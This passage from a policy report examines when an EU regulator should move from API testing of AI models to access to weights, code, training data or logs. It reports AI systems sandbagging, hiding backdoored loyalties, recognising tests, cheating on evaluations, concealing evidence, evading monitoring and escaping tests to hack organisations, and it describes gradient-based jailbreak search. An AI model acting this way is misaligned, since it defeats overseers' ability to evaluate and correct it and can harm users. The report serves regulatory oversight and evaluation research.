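Finally, the provider shouldn't be able to study the test while it is running. A provider that can see the questions could adjust its filters to them or train the next version of its model on them. The European Commission's implementing regulation lets the Commission require a provider to disable logging of its access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Disabling the provider's logging also removes a record that could help settle a later dispute about what the evaluators did, so the Commission should keep a complete log of its own.

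### How much time and access the Code of Practice expects

The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can sign to help show they comply with the AI Act, sets the benchmark of at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had far less time. Charnock and colleagues identify them as Apollo Research, a private evaluation organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute.

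With more time, evaluators can fix faults in their software and repeat surprising results. This can keep them from missing a dangerous ability or mistaking a fluke for one. The extra weeks take up the provider's staff time and may delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the provider appoint one person to coordinate the work, and that both sides follow emerging standards so that they spend less time negotiating terms.

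The Code is much less definite about access. It calls for signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to their three access levels and expect the standards to change over time. They read "best practice" as only the lowest level, AL1. On that reading, a provider could truthfully say it followed best practice even if its evaluators never saw an output probability.

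These provisions concern evaluators that companies bring in themselves and don't limit the AI Office, but they are still a useful benchmark. If the Office concluded after four days that API testing had failed, a provider could point out that the Code expects at least 20 days.

### When better API access is the next step

If an API test is inconclusive, the regulator should first ask whether the problem is API testing itself or the conditions of the test. If evaluators get mostly refusals, as in the virus case, they could test a version of the model without refusals through the same API. That could answer the question within days, so a demand for the weights would be hard to justify as necessary.

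Several disappointing results have a cheap remedy of this kind.

| What the evaluators see | Possible cause | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses most questions | Safety training | A version without refusals |
| A standard warning replaces the answer | An external filter | The same test with the filter off |
| The model fails without explanation | It declined or misread the task | Its chain of thought |
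| Scores vary widely between runs | Too few answers | A higher query limit, or output probabilities |
| An earlier result no longer appears | The provider changed the model | A fixed version |
| Long tasks remain unfinished | Too little time or capacity | A longer test or faster service |

Of these remedies, only output probabilities go beyond black-box access, and they still expose far less than the weights.

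A provider that refuses these requests can hardly argue that API testing is sufficient, because it is withholding what the testing needs to work. The regulator's records of what it requested and received then matter, because a court will want to see them. There are some questions a regulator can't answer even with a well-equipped API, and if it recognises one early, it shouldn't spend a month on further queries.

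### The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office's first major case under these powers began with two sets of break-ins. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies on 1 August, the day before its enforcement powers took effect.

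Reports differ on when the formal requests followed. The AI Office sent its first round to providers on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Euractiv links that number to questions about copyright and says that some developers of the most advanced models had to answer security questions, which covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring of how people use the models. Virkkunen didn't say which companies received the requests.

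OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests by 9 October, when the news agency dpa-AFX named both in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). A day later, InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026) reported Virkkunen's statement that the Commission had also written to some Chinese companies. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the Commission sent the two American companies their requests in October, with questions about the breaches themselves, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

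The Office most likely sent general questions in August and questions about the incidents in early October. It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received the August questions. They may have been among the providers the Commission left out because it was already talking to them.

Both companies had first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found these insufficient. That detail comes from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and other outlets repeat it from there, including Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If it is accurate, the Office followed the usual order, moving from talks and voluntary documents to formal questions.

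The finding alone wouldn't allow the Office to evaluate a model on the compliance ground, because that ground depends only on replies to formal requests.

The companies may also argue that the AI Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, takes this view in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report. He calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but can if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Virkkunen has said the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according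 to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

Scannell has the better argument about a model that never reaches the market, because the exemption has no clause ending it when a test goes wrong. The Commission's position is stronger once the company releases the model. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. An escape during testing would then be evidence of how well the provider had assessed the released model's risks. Stanciuc reports a similar theory from people familiar with the matter, who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

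The AI Office therefore needs to know which versions were involved, when each company released them in the EU, and whom the break-ins affected. It can get this information from documents. An API test would add little at this stage, because a model's behaviour in December doesn't show what its agents did in July.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had taken no further formal step. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, Stanciuc reports, citing Bloomberg. Formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. The AI Office doesn't have to wait for proceedings to seek access to a model, because the European Commission's implementing regulation allows it to use its investigative powers before they begin.

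## Signs that API tests cannot settle the question

Even a well-equipped API test can miss something important about a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers and to conceal that it did so. Four teams then searched for this objective without knowing what it was. Three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The fourth, which could only query the model through an API, did not.

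With only four teams, the experiment can't show that the task is impossible with API access, since a luckier or more skilful team might have succeeded. But the experimenters knew the objective was there, so they could tell that the fourth team had missed it (a false negative). A regulator doesn't know in advance what is there, so it has to look for signs that its own test may have missed something.

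Casper and colleagues make the general case against relying on queries. Testing can prove that a failure exists, but because evaluators can try only a finite number of inputs, finding no failures proves very little about the inputs they didn't try. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens (words or word fragments) than particles in the known universe.

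This argument applies to every model, so a regulator can't use it to decide when to escalate. If it were enough by itself, no API test would ever settle anything. To escalate, the regulator needs a specific reason to doubt a particular test result.

### Suspected sandbagging

A model is sandbagging when it performs below its real ability in a test. A developer could train a model to do this, or cause it by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training a model not to refuse may stop only its open refusals, so that it fails quietly instead. A regulator might suspect sandbagging if a model fails easy questions but answers harder ones, scores below a smaller model, or does much better after a trivial change to the prompt.

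Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether evaluators can trust such clues. One team prepared five models. It fine-tuned two to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a particular trigger, and gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had 160 hours of staff time to work out which models were sandbagging. It could query the models, read transcripts and measure internal states, but couldn't train them.

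The second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three benign models, although the scoring rules probably led it to exaggerate. The only model it recommended as fit for release, Cedar, was one of the two sandbagging models.

Most of the team's mistakes came from the kind of evidence an API provides. Cedar's errors looked like those of a genuinely weaker model. Changes to the prompt, including apparently random ones, often raised a benign model's scores at least as much as Cedar's. The team suspected one benign model, a copy of a small public model padded to look larger, partly because they expected better performance from a model of its apparent size. A regulator that treats disappointing scores as proof of sandbagging could easily make the same mistake.

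Deception probes, which are classifiers that look for internal states associated with dishonesty, did somewhat better. They gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, but they also gave high readings for the double negatives, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. The probes gave no useful signal on Oak, the other sandbagging model.

In a second phase, the team had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It fine-tuned most of them on a single correct answer to a test question and checked whether the score jumped. The team's estimated probability that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time. The researchers later found that the same method would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points on the one test where it underperformed.

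Fine-tuning also raised some benign models' scores, in one case by 10 points, so a jump doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. But a regulator that wants to know whether a model can help someone make a virus needs to measure the model's full ability. It would need to prove that someone concealed that ability only if it wanted to accuse the provider of rigging the test.

Training the models to stop refusing revealed none of the sandbagging, so testing a version without refusals does not solve this problem. Fine-tuning on correct answers requires more than black-box access, but the provider can offer it without handing over the weights.

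The paper acknowledges the experiment's limits: it used artificial sandbagging, only ten models including a trial round, and one team of investigators. Models that sandbag for some other reason might resist fine-tuning better, or might reveal the sandbagging in their written reasoning. API methods worked fairly well in the trial round, where the models were simpler. In 40 hours, the team caught one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms.

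### When the model's reasoning is missing or uninformative

When METR did a preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025, it said that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had too little of the information it needed to interpret its results. Uuk quotes these statements to support giving the European Commission access to weights and infrastructure. But the missing information Uuk identifies is the model's internal reasoning, and an evaluator can read a chain of thought through an API. This gap is therefore a stronger argument for an API that exposes this reasoning than for access to the weights.

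OpenAI has since given METR API access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought and to a version of the model without safeguards, for the evaluation that METR (2026) published in June.

This remedy may not last, because newer models can do more of their work without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A regulator can check for this by giving a model questions that need several steps. If the model answers correctly but its written reasoning is very short or doesn't lead to the answer, the absence of suspicious reasoning is weak evidence that the model isn't sandbagging.

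### Weak elicitation and suppressed knowledge

A test can underestimate a model because the evaluators did too little elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show the full extent of what it can do. The most obvious sign is a score that keeps rising whenever they improve the prompts or tools, since nobody can say where it would have stopped. More time and more attempts through the API are usually the right response.

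A provider's claim that it has removed dangerous knowledge from a model is a stronger reason to ask for more access. Che and colleagues tested such claims with a small open model, Llama 3 8B. They applied eight methods meant to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology, producing 65 versions of the model, including one public release. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 kinds of attack. Five acted through the prompt, as an API user would, and six altered the model's internal states or its weights.

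The original model answered 70% of the questions on a multiple-choice test correctly. The most successful removal method cut this to 26%, about what guessing would achieve. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, so an evaluator with only API access would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best attack on the model's internals raised it to 66%. Fine-tuning could undo even the leading removal methods within 16 training steps. One method was more resistant, at 36%, but it damaged the model so badly that its writing was often not fluent.

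In the virus example, a low score from a version without refusals may therefore still be misleading. If the provider says it trained the knowledge out, the AI Office has good grounds to request fine-tuning, because more questions through the API are unlikely to show whether the knowledge is absent or suppressed.

The provider could fairly object that its customers can't alter the model's internals, so this kind of attack exaggerates today's risk. But Che and colleagues found that models vulnerable to tampering also tended to be vulnerable to prompt attacks, and that fine-tuning usually recovered more than the best prompt attack did. A fine-tuning test therefore gives a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might achieve. It also shows what a thief could do with stolen weights. Some of the recovered score could come from new learning, since part of the fine-tuning used biology papers,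 although so few steps leave little room for that. It is less certain that the results carry over to much larger models.

Some scores are unreliable for reasons unrelated to access. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours.

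METR didn't regard any of these figures as robust. It had good API access, but the model could exploit the test. Access to the weights would have helped little, and a regulator in this position should build a better test before asking for weights.

### Awareness of being tested

If a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, the results may not apply to ordinary use. For example, *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control robots, examined the written reasoning of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash during hazardous tasks. The model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others.

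That gap doesn't prove that suspicion made the model more careful. The model may have been most suspicious when the danger was most obvious, and it might have avoided obvious dangers anyway. In one episode, the model's reasoning included statements that the scene was a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but the model still carried out the unsafe instruction.

Regulators can use two methods from the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) to check a model for test awareness. They can count how often the model mentions being tested, or they can show it transcripts and ask it to tell tests from real use. The UK institute took its examples of real use from its staff's work with Claude Code, a programming tool. It also warns that some suspicion may be unavoidable, because many of the dangerous situations it tests rarely occur in ordinary use.

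A useful warning sign is that a model mentions tests much more often during an evaluation than in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison, but cautions that a model that never mentions being tested may still have recognised the test.

More realistic tests can solve much of this problem without deeper access to the model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared conventional tests of GPT-5.2 with tests that simulate its ordinary use. The conventional tests produced far more signs of awareness than real traffic did. In the simulated tests, all three measures of awareness were within 2.6 times the level in real traffic. A regulator that wants to build such tests will probably need samples of real conversations from the provider, which raises privacy problems but does not require access to the model's internals.

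A model's internal states can still show what it doesn't write down. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that trains one copy of a model to describe an internal state in plain English and a second copy to rebuild the state from that description. The closer the rebuilt state comes to the original, the more information the description must contain. Anthropic used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't write this down.

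No API test could have found this directly. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the training explicitly rewards descriptions for matching the model's reasoning. They therefore confirmed their cases with other methods, and a regulator should do the same.

If doubts remain, the regulator can also narrow its conclusions. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends this when a model may have recognised the test. The AI Office could report that the model refused dangerous requests under certain test conditions, and leave open whether it refuses them in general. That is enough for some decisions and requires nothing more from the provider.

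### Hidden behaviour with a rare trigger

Suppose a model behaves dangerously whenever a particular combination of circumstances occurs, which happens in one conversation out of a million. An evaluator who runs 200,000 randomly chosen conversations has only about an 18% chance of seeing the behaviour, and would need to run about three million to reach 95%. A regulator should suspect such a trigger if several users report the same strange behaviour, their reports share some detail, and evaluators can't reproduce it. It also has reason for concern if the provider trained the model on data from a source that someone may have tampered with.

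For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned models of three sizes to favour a certain politician under narrow conditions by encouraging users to take extreme and harmful actions. The models did this in about 70% of conversations where the conditions were present, and behaved normally when the conditions were absent.

The researchers then audited the models with five kinds of query. When the auditors didn't know which politician to look for, none of the 1,800 answers from the main set of models revealed the loyalty, even if the auditors knew the conditions that triggered it. An automated auditing agent couldn't reliably tell the altered models from normal ones either. The queries worked a little better once the auditors knew the politician's name, but no technique succeeded in more than 17% of attempts on any model.

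The training data revealed much more. A second language model rated samples of the data for anything worrying and picked out planted examples even when they made up a small share of the total, though less precisely as that share fell. This is a good argument for letting regulators see training data. It isn't evidence for or against access to the weights, because Lamerton and Roger didn't try any tools that examine a model's internals.

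Fine-tuning may be another way to reveal hidden behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes training a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples, which exposed such behaviours even though the investigators didn't know what triggered them. The examples didn't have to resemble the behaviour closely. Nobody has yet compared this method properly with other auditing tools, so a regulator could try it but shouldn't depend on it.

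API methods can find narrow behaviours too. One of the models in Sheshadri and colleagues' study gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. An AI agent that could only chat with the model rarely detected this. Tools that examine the model's internals didn't help. But when the agent had the model write the user's messages as well as its own, the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

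This technique does not require access to the model's internals, but it may require more control over the conversation format than an ordinary customer account allows. A regulator that suspects a rare trigger should therefore ask for that control early.

### What deeper access adds when the tools are weak

Deeper access is useful only if evaluators have tools that work. Sheshadri and colleagues provide the most extensive comparison of such tools. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

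| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus the three best API tools, tested separately | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat plus an internal adjustment meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best API tools, which used another language model to produce many varied prompts, outperformed every white-box tool. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but lowered it by three to four points on models trained more thoroughly not to confess. On the hardest models, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

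Extra information can make an investigation worse by creating false leads. When researchers adjusted a model's internal states to make it more honest, it often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the investigating agent wasted time on them. In other cases, a tool found a real clue that the agent didn't understand. One tool pointed to programming competitions when the agent was investigating a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code.

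These results suggest that white-box access does not automatically improve an audit. But the agent used a fairly small model, and more capable investigators might get more out of the same tools. The researchers had also planted every behaviour, and behaviours that arise naturally may be easier or harder to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report better results on a benchmark with one deliberately misaligned model, where agents that could read descriptions of the model's internal states outperformed those using other methods and could succeed without the model's training data.

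The developers' own interpretability teams have turned to more practical goals. Anthropic's team used to concentrate on understanding models completely, but according to Lindsey's December 2026 update, it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which it explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These teams have unrestricted access to their companies' models and years of experience with them, so outside inspectors who spend a few weeks with a model shouldn't expect to understand it completely.

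Because written reasoning is becoming less informative, Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve tools that inspect a model's internals. He doesn't conclude that evaluators should return to API tests. Both methods have weaknesses, and the failure of one is not evidence that the other works.

The experiments are easier to reconcile if we distinguish between reading a model's internals and fine-tuning it. Sheshadri and colleagues' white-box tools read or adjusted internal states without fine-tuning. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, reading internal states gave ambiguous results, while fine-tuning exposed Cedar. Che and colleagues recovered most of the suppressed knowledge by fine-tuning. The case for escalation is therefore strongest when a regulator wants to fine-tune a model to find a suppressed ability, and weaker when it wants to search the internals for something it can't describe.

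Before relying on the tools, a regulator could give its evaluators several open models, some with a planted behaviour and some without, and see whether the tools help them identify which models have it. If they can't, the same tools are unlikely to justify exposing a provider's internals. A positive reading from the provider's model is a reason to investigate further if the tools pass this test. A negative reading deserves less trust, since Oak's probes stayed uninformative while the model was sandbagging.

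Brundage and colleagues expect access to model internals to matter more as API tests reach their limits, but note that outsiders still rarely get it. Independent evaluators have therefore had few chances to try tools for examining internals on the most capable models, which makes those tools harder to improve.

### Results that conflict with internal data or incidents

A regulator may not realize that its own test is inadequate until it sees the provider's results. Suppose the AI Office finds that a model completes 10% of a set of virology tasks, but the provider's internal report gives 40%. The provider may have used a fine-tuned version, better tools or more attempts per task. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can interpret and check reported results more accurately if they know the company's methods, including whether it tested fine-tuned versions.

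The AI Office should therefore ask how the provider ran its test and repeat it through the API under the same conditions. If the scores then agree, the first test was weak and the problem is solved. If they still differ widely, the API may be serving a different model, and the Office has strong reason to inspect the provider's systems.

Incidents can reveal behaviour that no test has produced. OpenAI told METR that GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved inside the company, including by trying to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported these cases, but would worry more if future models showed far fewer problems, because they might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR believes ordinary pre-release testing cannot establish whether this has happened, since doing so "requires deep access to internal systems".

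Successful safety training would also produce a fall in detected misbehaviour, so a regulator can't demand deeper access every time a model improves. A better sign would be a sudden fall after the provider had used the monitor's findings, or the chain of thought itself, to train the model. METR credits OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, because such training would put pressure on a model to conceal its intentions. Before requesting deeper access, the regulator can ask the provider in writing whether it trains its models this way.

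After an incident such as the July break-ins, an API test can't show what the model did. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, an outside regulator who arrives after the event typically has only black-box access and so relies on the company for the logs and tool records that would show it. Lindsey adds that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Interpretability tools might help with that, but logs should come first because they record what the model did, while the tools only support an interpretation of why.

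### Questions that no output can answer

For some questions, no API test result would give a regulator the answer, so the regulator doesn't need to test first. One example is whether a provider trained its model on illegal material. A model that never produces such material may still have learned from it. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used datasets that found child abuse content others had overlooked.

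Asking a model why it made a decision is no substitute for examining how it did so. Casper and colleagues note that language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning. A model's explanation that it rejected a loan application because the applicant's income was too low may sound reasonable and still be wrong.

In 2021, during the debate on the draft AI Act, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Google has a point about performance, since the code of a language model reveals little about its abilities. But if a regulator wants to know whether a monitoring system records every action of the company's AI agents, the code and logs are the most direct evidence.

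In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR examined whether AI agents inside four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Tests could show what the agents were able to do, but not whether the companies' security and monitoring would catch or stop them. METR therefore used confidential information from the companies as well as its own evaluations. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in early 2026, but couldn't have made them highly robust.

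The participating companies could redact information or withdraw without public notice. A regulator with legal powers could insist on answers, which matters more for a question like this than any improvement to the API.

API tests cannot prove that a model will never do something dangerous, because they cover a finite number of inputs. Fully understanding the model's internal calculations could in principle offer stronger assurance, but Casper and colleagues regard scaling up such analysis as an open problem. A regulator that asks for deeper access to obtain a guarantee will expose the provider's secrets without getting one.

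### Which signs call for more than a better API

| Sign | What it suggests | Could better API access resolve it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails easy questions or scores below a smaller model | Sandbagging, poor elicitation or simply a weaker model | Sometimes, if the chain of thought explains the failures; otherwise fine-tuning |
| Correct answers come with little or no relevant reasoning | The chain of thought no longer shows how the model reaches its answers | No, though tools for reading internals are also unreliable |
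| The score keeps rising as prompts and tools improve | Weak elicitation | Usually, with more time and attempts |
| The provider says it has removed dangerous knowledge | The knowledge may only be suppressed | Rarely; fine-tuning is a better test |
| The model mentions tests more often in evaluations than in real use | The results may not apply to ordinary use | Often, with realistic tests, though these may require usage data |
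| Users report similar behaviour that evaluators can't reproduce | A rare trigger | Sometimes, with more varied prompts and control over the conversation format; otherwise training data or fine-tuning |
| The provider's internal scores are much higher | Different methods or a different model version | Usually, if the provider explains its methods |
| An incident shows behaviour that no test produced | Unusual conditions, or a cause outside the model | Only in part; logs are needed to establish what happened |
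| The question concerns training data, monitoring or the provider's conduct | The evidence lies outside the model's answers | No |

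## Choosing between weights, source code, training data and infrastructure

When a regulator decides that API tests can't answer its question, it has to work out where the evidence is. It needs to work with the trained model to find out whether the model has a hidden ability, and it needs a filter's code and settings to find out which requests the filter blocks. It needs the training data to investigate a copyright complaint and logs to investigate an incident. The weights are probably the provider's most valuable secret, but they would help only with the question about hidden abilities.

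Sometimes a written answer makes deeper access unnecessary. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made the evaluators more confident that their results weren't misleading. A regulator can begin with a similar list and request deeper access only to check the answers that matter most.

### Fine-tuning and internal states

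When evaluators fine-tune a model to look for a suppressed ability, they should give the same training to a comparable model known to lack it. If both models improve equally, the training probably taught them the answers, and the result is weak evidence of what the provider's model could do before.

A failed attempt to bring out an ability through fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model lacks it, because the evaluators may have chosen poor settings. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning usually requires carefully configured code and settings, which developers often select after weeks or months of testing. The regulator should therefore ask for the provider's fine-tuning code along with access to the model, or have the provider's engineers help set up the run.

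Access to gradients lets evaluators search for prompts that defeat the safeguards. A program calculates which change to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely, makes the change and repeats. The result often looks like gibberish, so a human tester is unlikely to think of it. Customers don't need gradients to use such a prompt. Casper and colleagues report that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were prompts that researchers had developed on open models.

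The experiments on hidden behaviour suggest that reading a model's internal states works better for answering a narrow question, such as whether the model recognises a test without writing that it does, than for a general search for problems.

No test of the weights will show who approved a release, which filters surround the model or what it did for a particular user.

This work needs machine-learning engineers, specialists such as virologists who can judge the model's answers, and a lot of computing power. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, so even running it requires a server with several high-end AI chips. Fine-tuning all the weights takes several times as much memory, though training only a small part of the model takes much less. Few regulators own such equipment, which is a practical reason to do the work on the provider's computers.

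### Source code for filters, routing and training

Source code is most useful for examining the parts of an AI service that people programmed, such as the filters that block certain questions and answers and the rules that route each request to a model. Someone testing through the API can see that a request failed, but often can't tell whether the model or a filter stopped it.

Routing also affects how far a regulator can trust its API tests. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company may change its routing for some users or at certain times of day, which can materially alter the risk. An inspector can read the routing rules and check whether the regulator's test requests reached the same model as other users' requests.

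The training code shows which behaviour the developer rewarded. If a developer says it never penalises a model for what the model writes in its chain of thought, an inspector can check that claim against the code and the records of the training runs that used it.

A regulator can learn little from source code about what a model can do, and the code may not be the version the company actually runs. Important values, such as how suspicious a request must look before a filter blocks it, are often in separate settings files. The regulator should ask for the relevant code, its settings and the record of what the company installed and when. Reviewing this material requires experienced software engineers but very little computing power, unless the regulator also wants to run the system.

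### Volkswagen's engine software

Volkswagen's diesel cars show what examining code can add to testing. US regulators tested cars in a laboratory on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. Each car followed a fixed, public schedule of speeds.

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues drove three diesel cars in California with portable measuring equipment on board. Over five routes, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, though both had stayed below it on the laboratory cycle. The third car exceeded the limit only on a hilly rural route. The report didn't name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two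 worst cars as Volkswagens.

The road tests were also black-box tests. They exposed the problem by changing the driving conditions, without anyone having to read code. However, they couldn't show why emissions were so high, since hills and traffic also affect emissions.

*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) described the mechanism. When the car started, software in its Bosch engine control unit checked temperatures and air pressure. If these were within certain limits, the software treated the drive as a possible test and kept emissions low. It then kept comparing the distance travelled and the time taken with stored curves that matched official test schedules. Once the drive no longer matched any of the curves, the software switched to normal driving mode, with weaker emission controls.

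Four versions of the software, apparently released in December 2014, also checked whether the steering wheel had turned more than 20 degrees, since a car being tested on rollers doesn't need to steer. California's regulator had already begun investigating by then, and an inspector with only an older version would have missed this check.

Contag and colleagues worked without the source code, analysing the compiled software, the form that a computer runs, with the help of Bosch documents that car enthusiasts had traded online. They then wrote a program to look for the same mechanism in 963 copies of engine software. It successfully analysed 924 and found a potential defeat device, code that weakens emission controls outside a test, in 406 of them. Of these, 333 had at least one active test profile.

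The other 73 contained the code, but their settings disabled every profile. According to UC San Diego, carmakers switched the code on by entering specific parameters. An inspector with the code but not the settings could therefore have accused a manufacturer of using a function that was turned off. The function's name would not have revealed its purpose either, because Bosch's documents called the test detector an "acoustic condition".

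The program took less than two minutes per copy on average, but it could only find a mechanism that the researchers already understood. They also found a timer-based device in the Fiat 500X, which their program wasn't built to detect.

Regulators have less intrusive options than reading the code themselves. ICCT (2016), a research organisation that had commissioned the road tests, explains that US carmakers must list and justify every auxiliary emission control device when they apply for approval. This requirement didn't stop Volkswagen, but an undeclared device is easier to penalise than a suspicious gap in emissions. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* page also describes a seven-step method for finding such devices through vehicle tests alone. An AI regulator could ask for a list of every rule that treats some users or requests differently. It could also run the equivalent of a road test by sending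 its test questions from ordinary accounts that the provider can't link to the regulator.

The Volkswagen analogy fails for learned behaviour. Volkswagen's test detector consisted of explicit comparisons that an engineer could find in the code. If a language model has learned to recognise tests, its source code contains no such rule. A model that sandbags and one that doesn't could share identical code, because the difference is in the weights, and nobody can yet search weights as reliably as Contag and colleagues searched engine software. A model may also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas somebody had to choose the curves for the cars.

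The comparison works much better for the software around a model. A rule that sent a regulator's requests to a more cautious model would closely resemble Volkswagen's device, and an inspector could find it in the code or settings. Contag and colleagues could collect old versions of the engine software from a repair portal and from enthusiasts, but an AI provider keeps its software on its own servers and can replace it overnight. The regulator may therefore have to order the provider to preserve earlier versions.

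### Training data for copyright and data quality

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Suppose a publisher complains that a provider used its articles despite a valid opt-out. The regulator could choose several hundred distinctive passages from the articles and watch the provider search the training data for them. The regulator should also include some passages it knows are in the data, to check that the search works.

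If the search finds the articles, the regulator also needs the collection records, which show when the provider copied the articles and whether the opt-out was in place. The data still can't settle every legal question. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers disagree about how far US fair use covers training on copyrighted work, but Casper and colleagues think auditors may need the data to assess this properly. An API test is a weaker substitute because it is informative only if the model recites a long passage.

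For high-risk systems, the AI Act also sets standards for the quality of training data. Inspectors can often check this quality with a random sample. If they find no wrong labels in 1,000 sampled records, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all records have wrong labels. A sample of this size is much less useful for finding tampered data, because a few hundred harmful examples could be hidden among many millions. To find those examples, inspectors need to search the whole dataset.

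Regulators can also use training data to check whether a model was trained on the questions in a test, which would inflate its score. But finding harmful material in the data doesn't prove that it changed the model's behaviour, so the regulator still has to test the model for that.

Inspecting training data requires data engineers and people who know the subject, such as copyright lawyers or recruitment specialists. It needs plenty of storage but few AI chips, and the provider can usually run the searches on its own systems. Sampling also limits how much personal information inspectors see, since training data often includes personal details they don't need.

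### Logs and infrastructure

Infrastructure access helps regulators investigate a company's security, its undisclosed models and its past incidents. To judge security, inspectors can check who has permission to copy the weights, look at how the company stores them and try to break in. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may protect its public API well but leave its weights or training systems exposed. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the product's filters.

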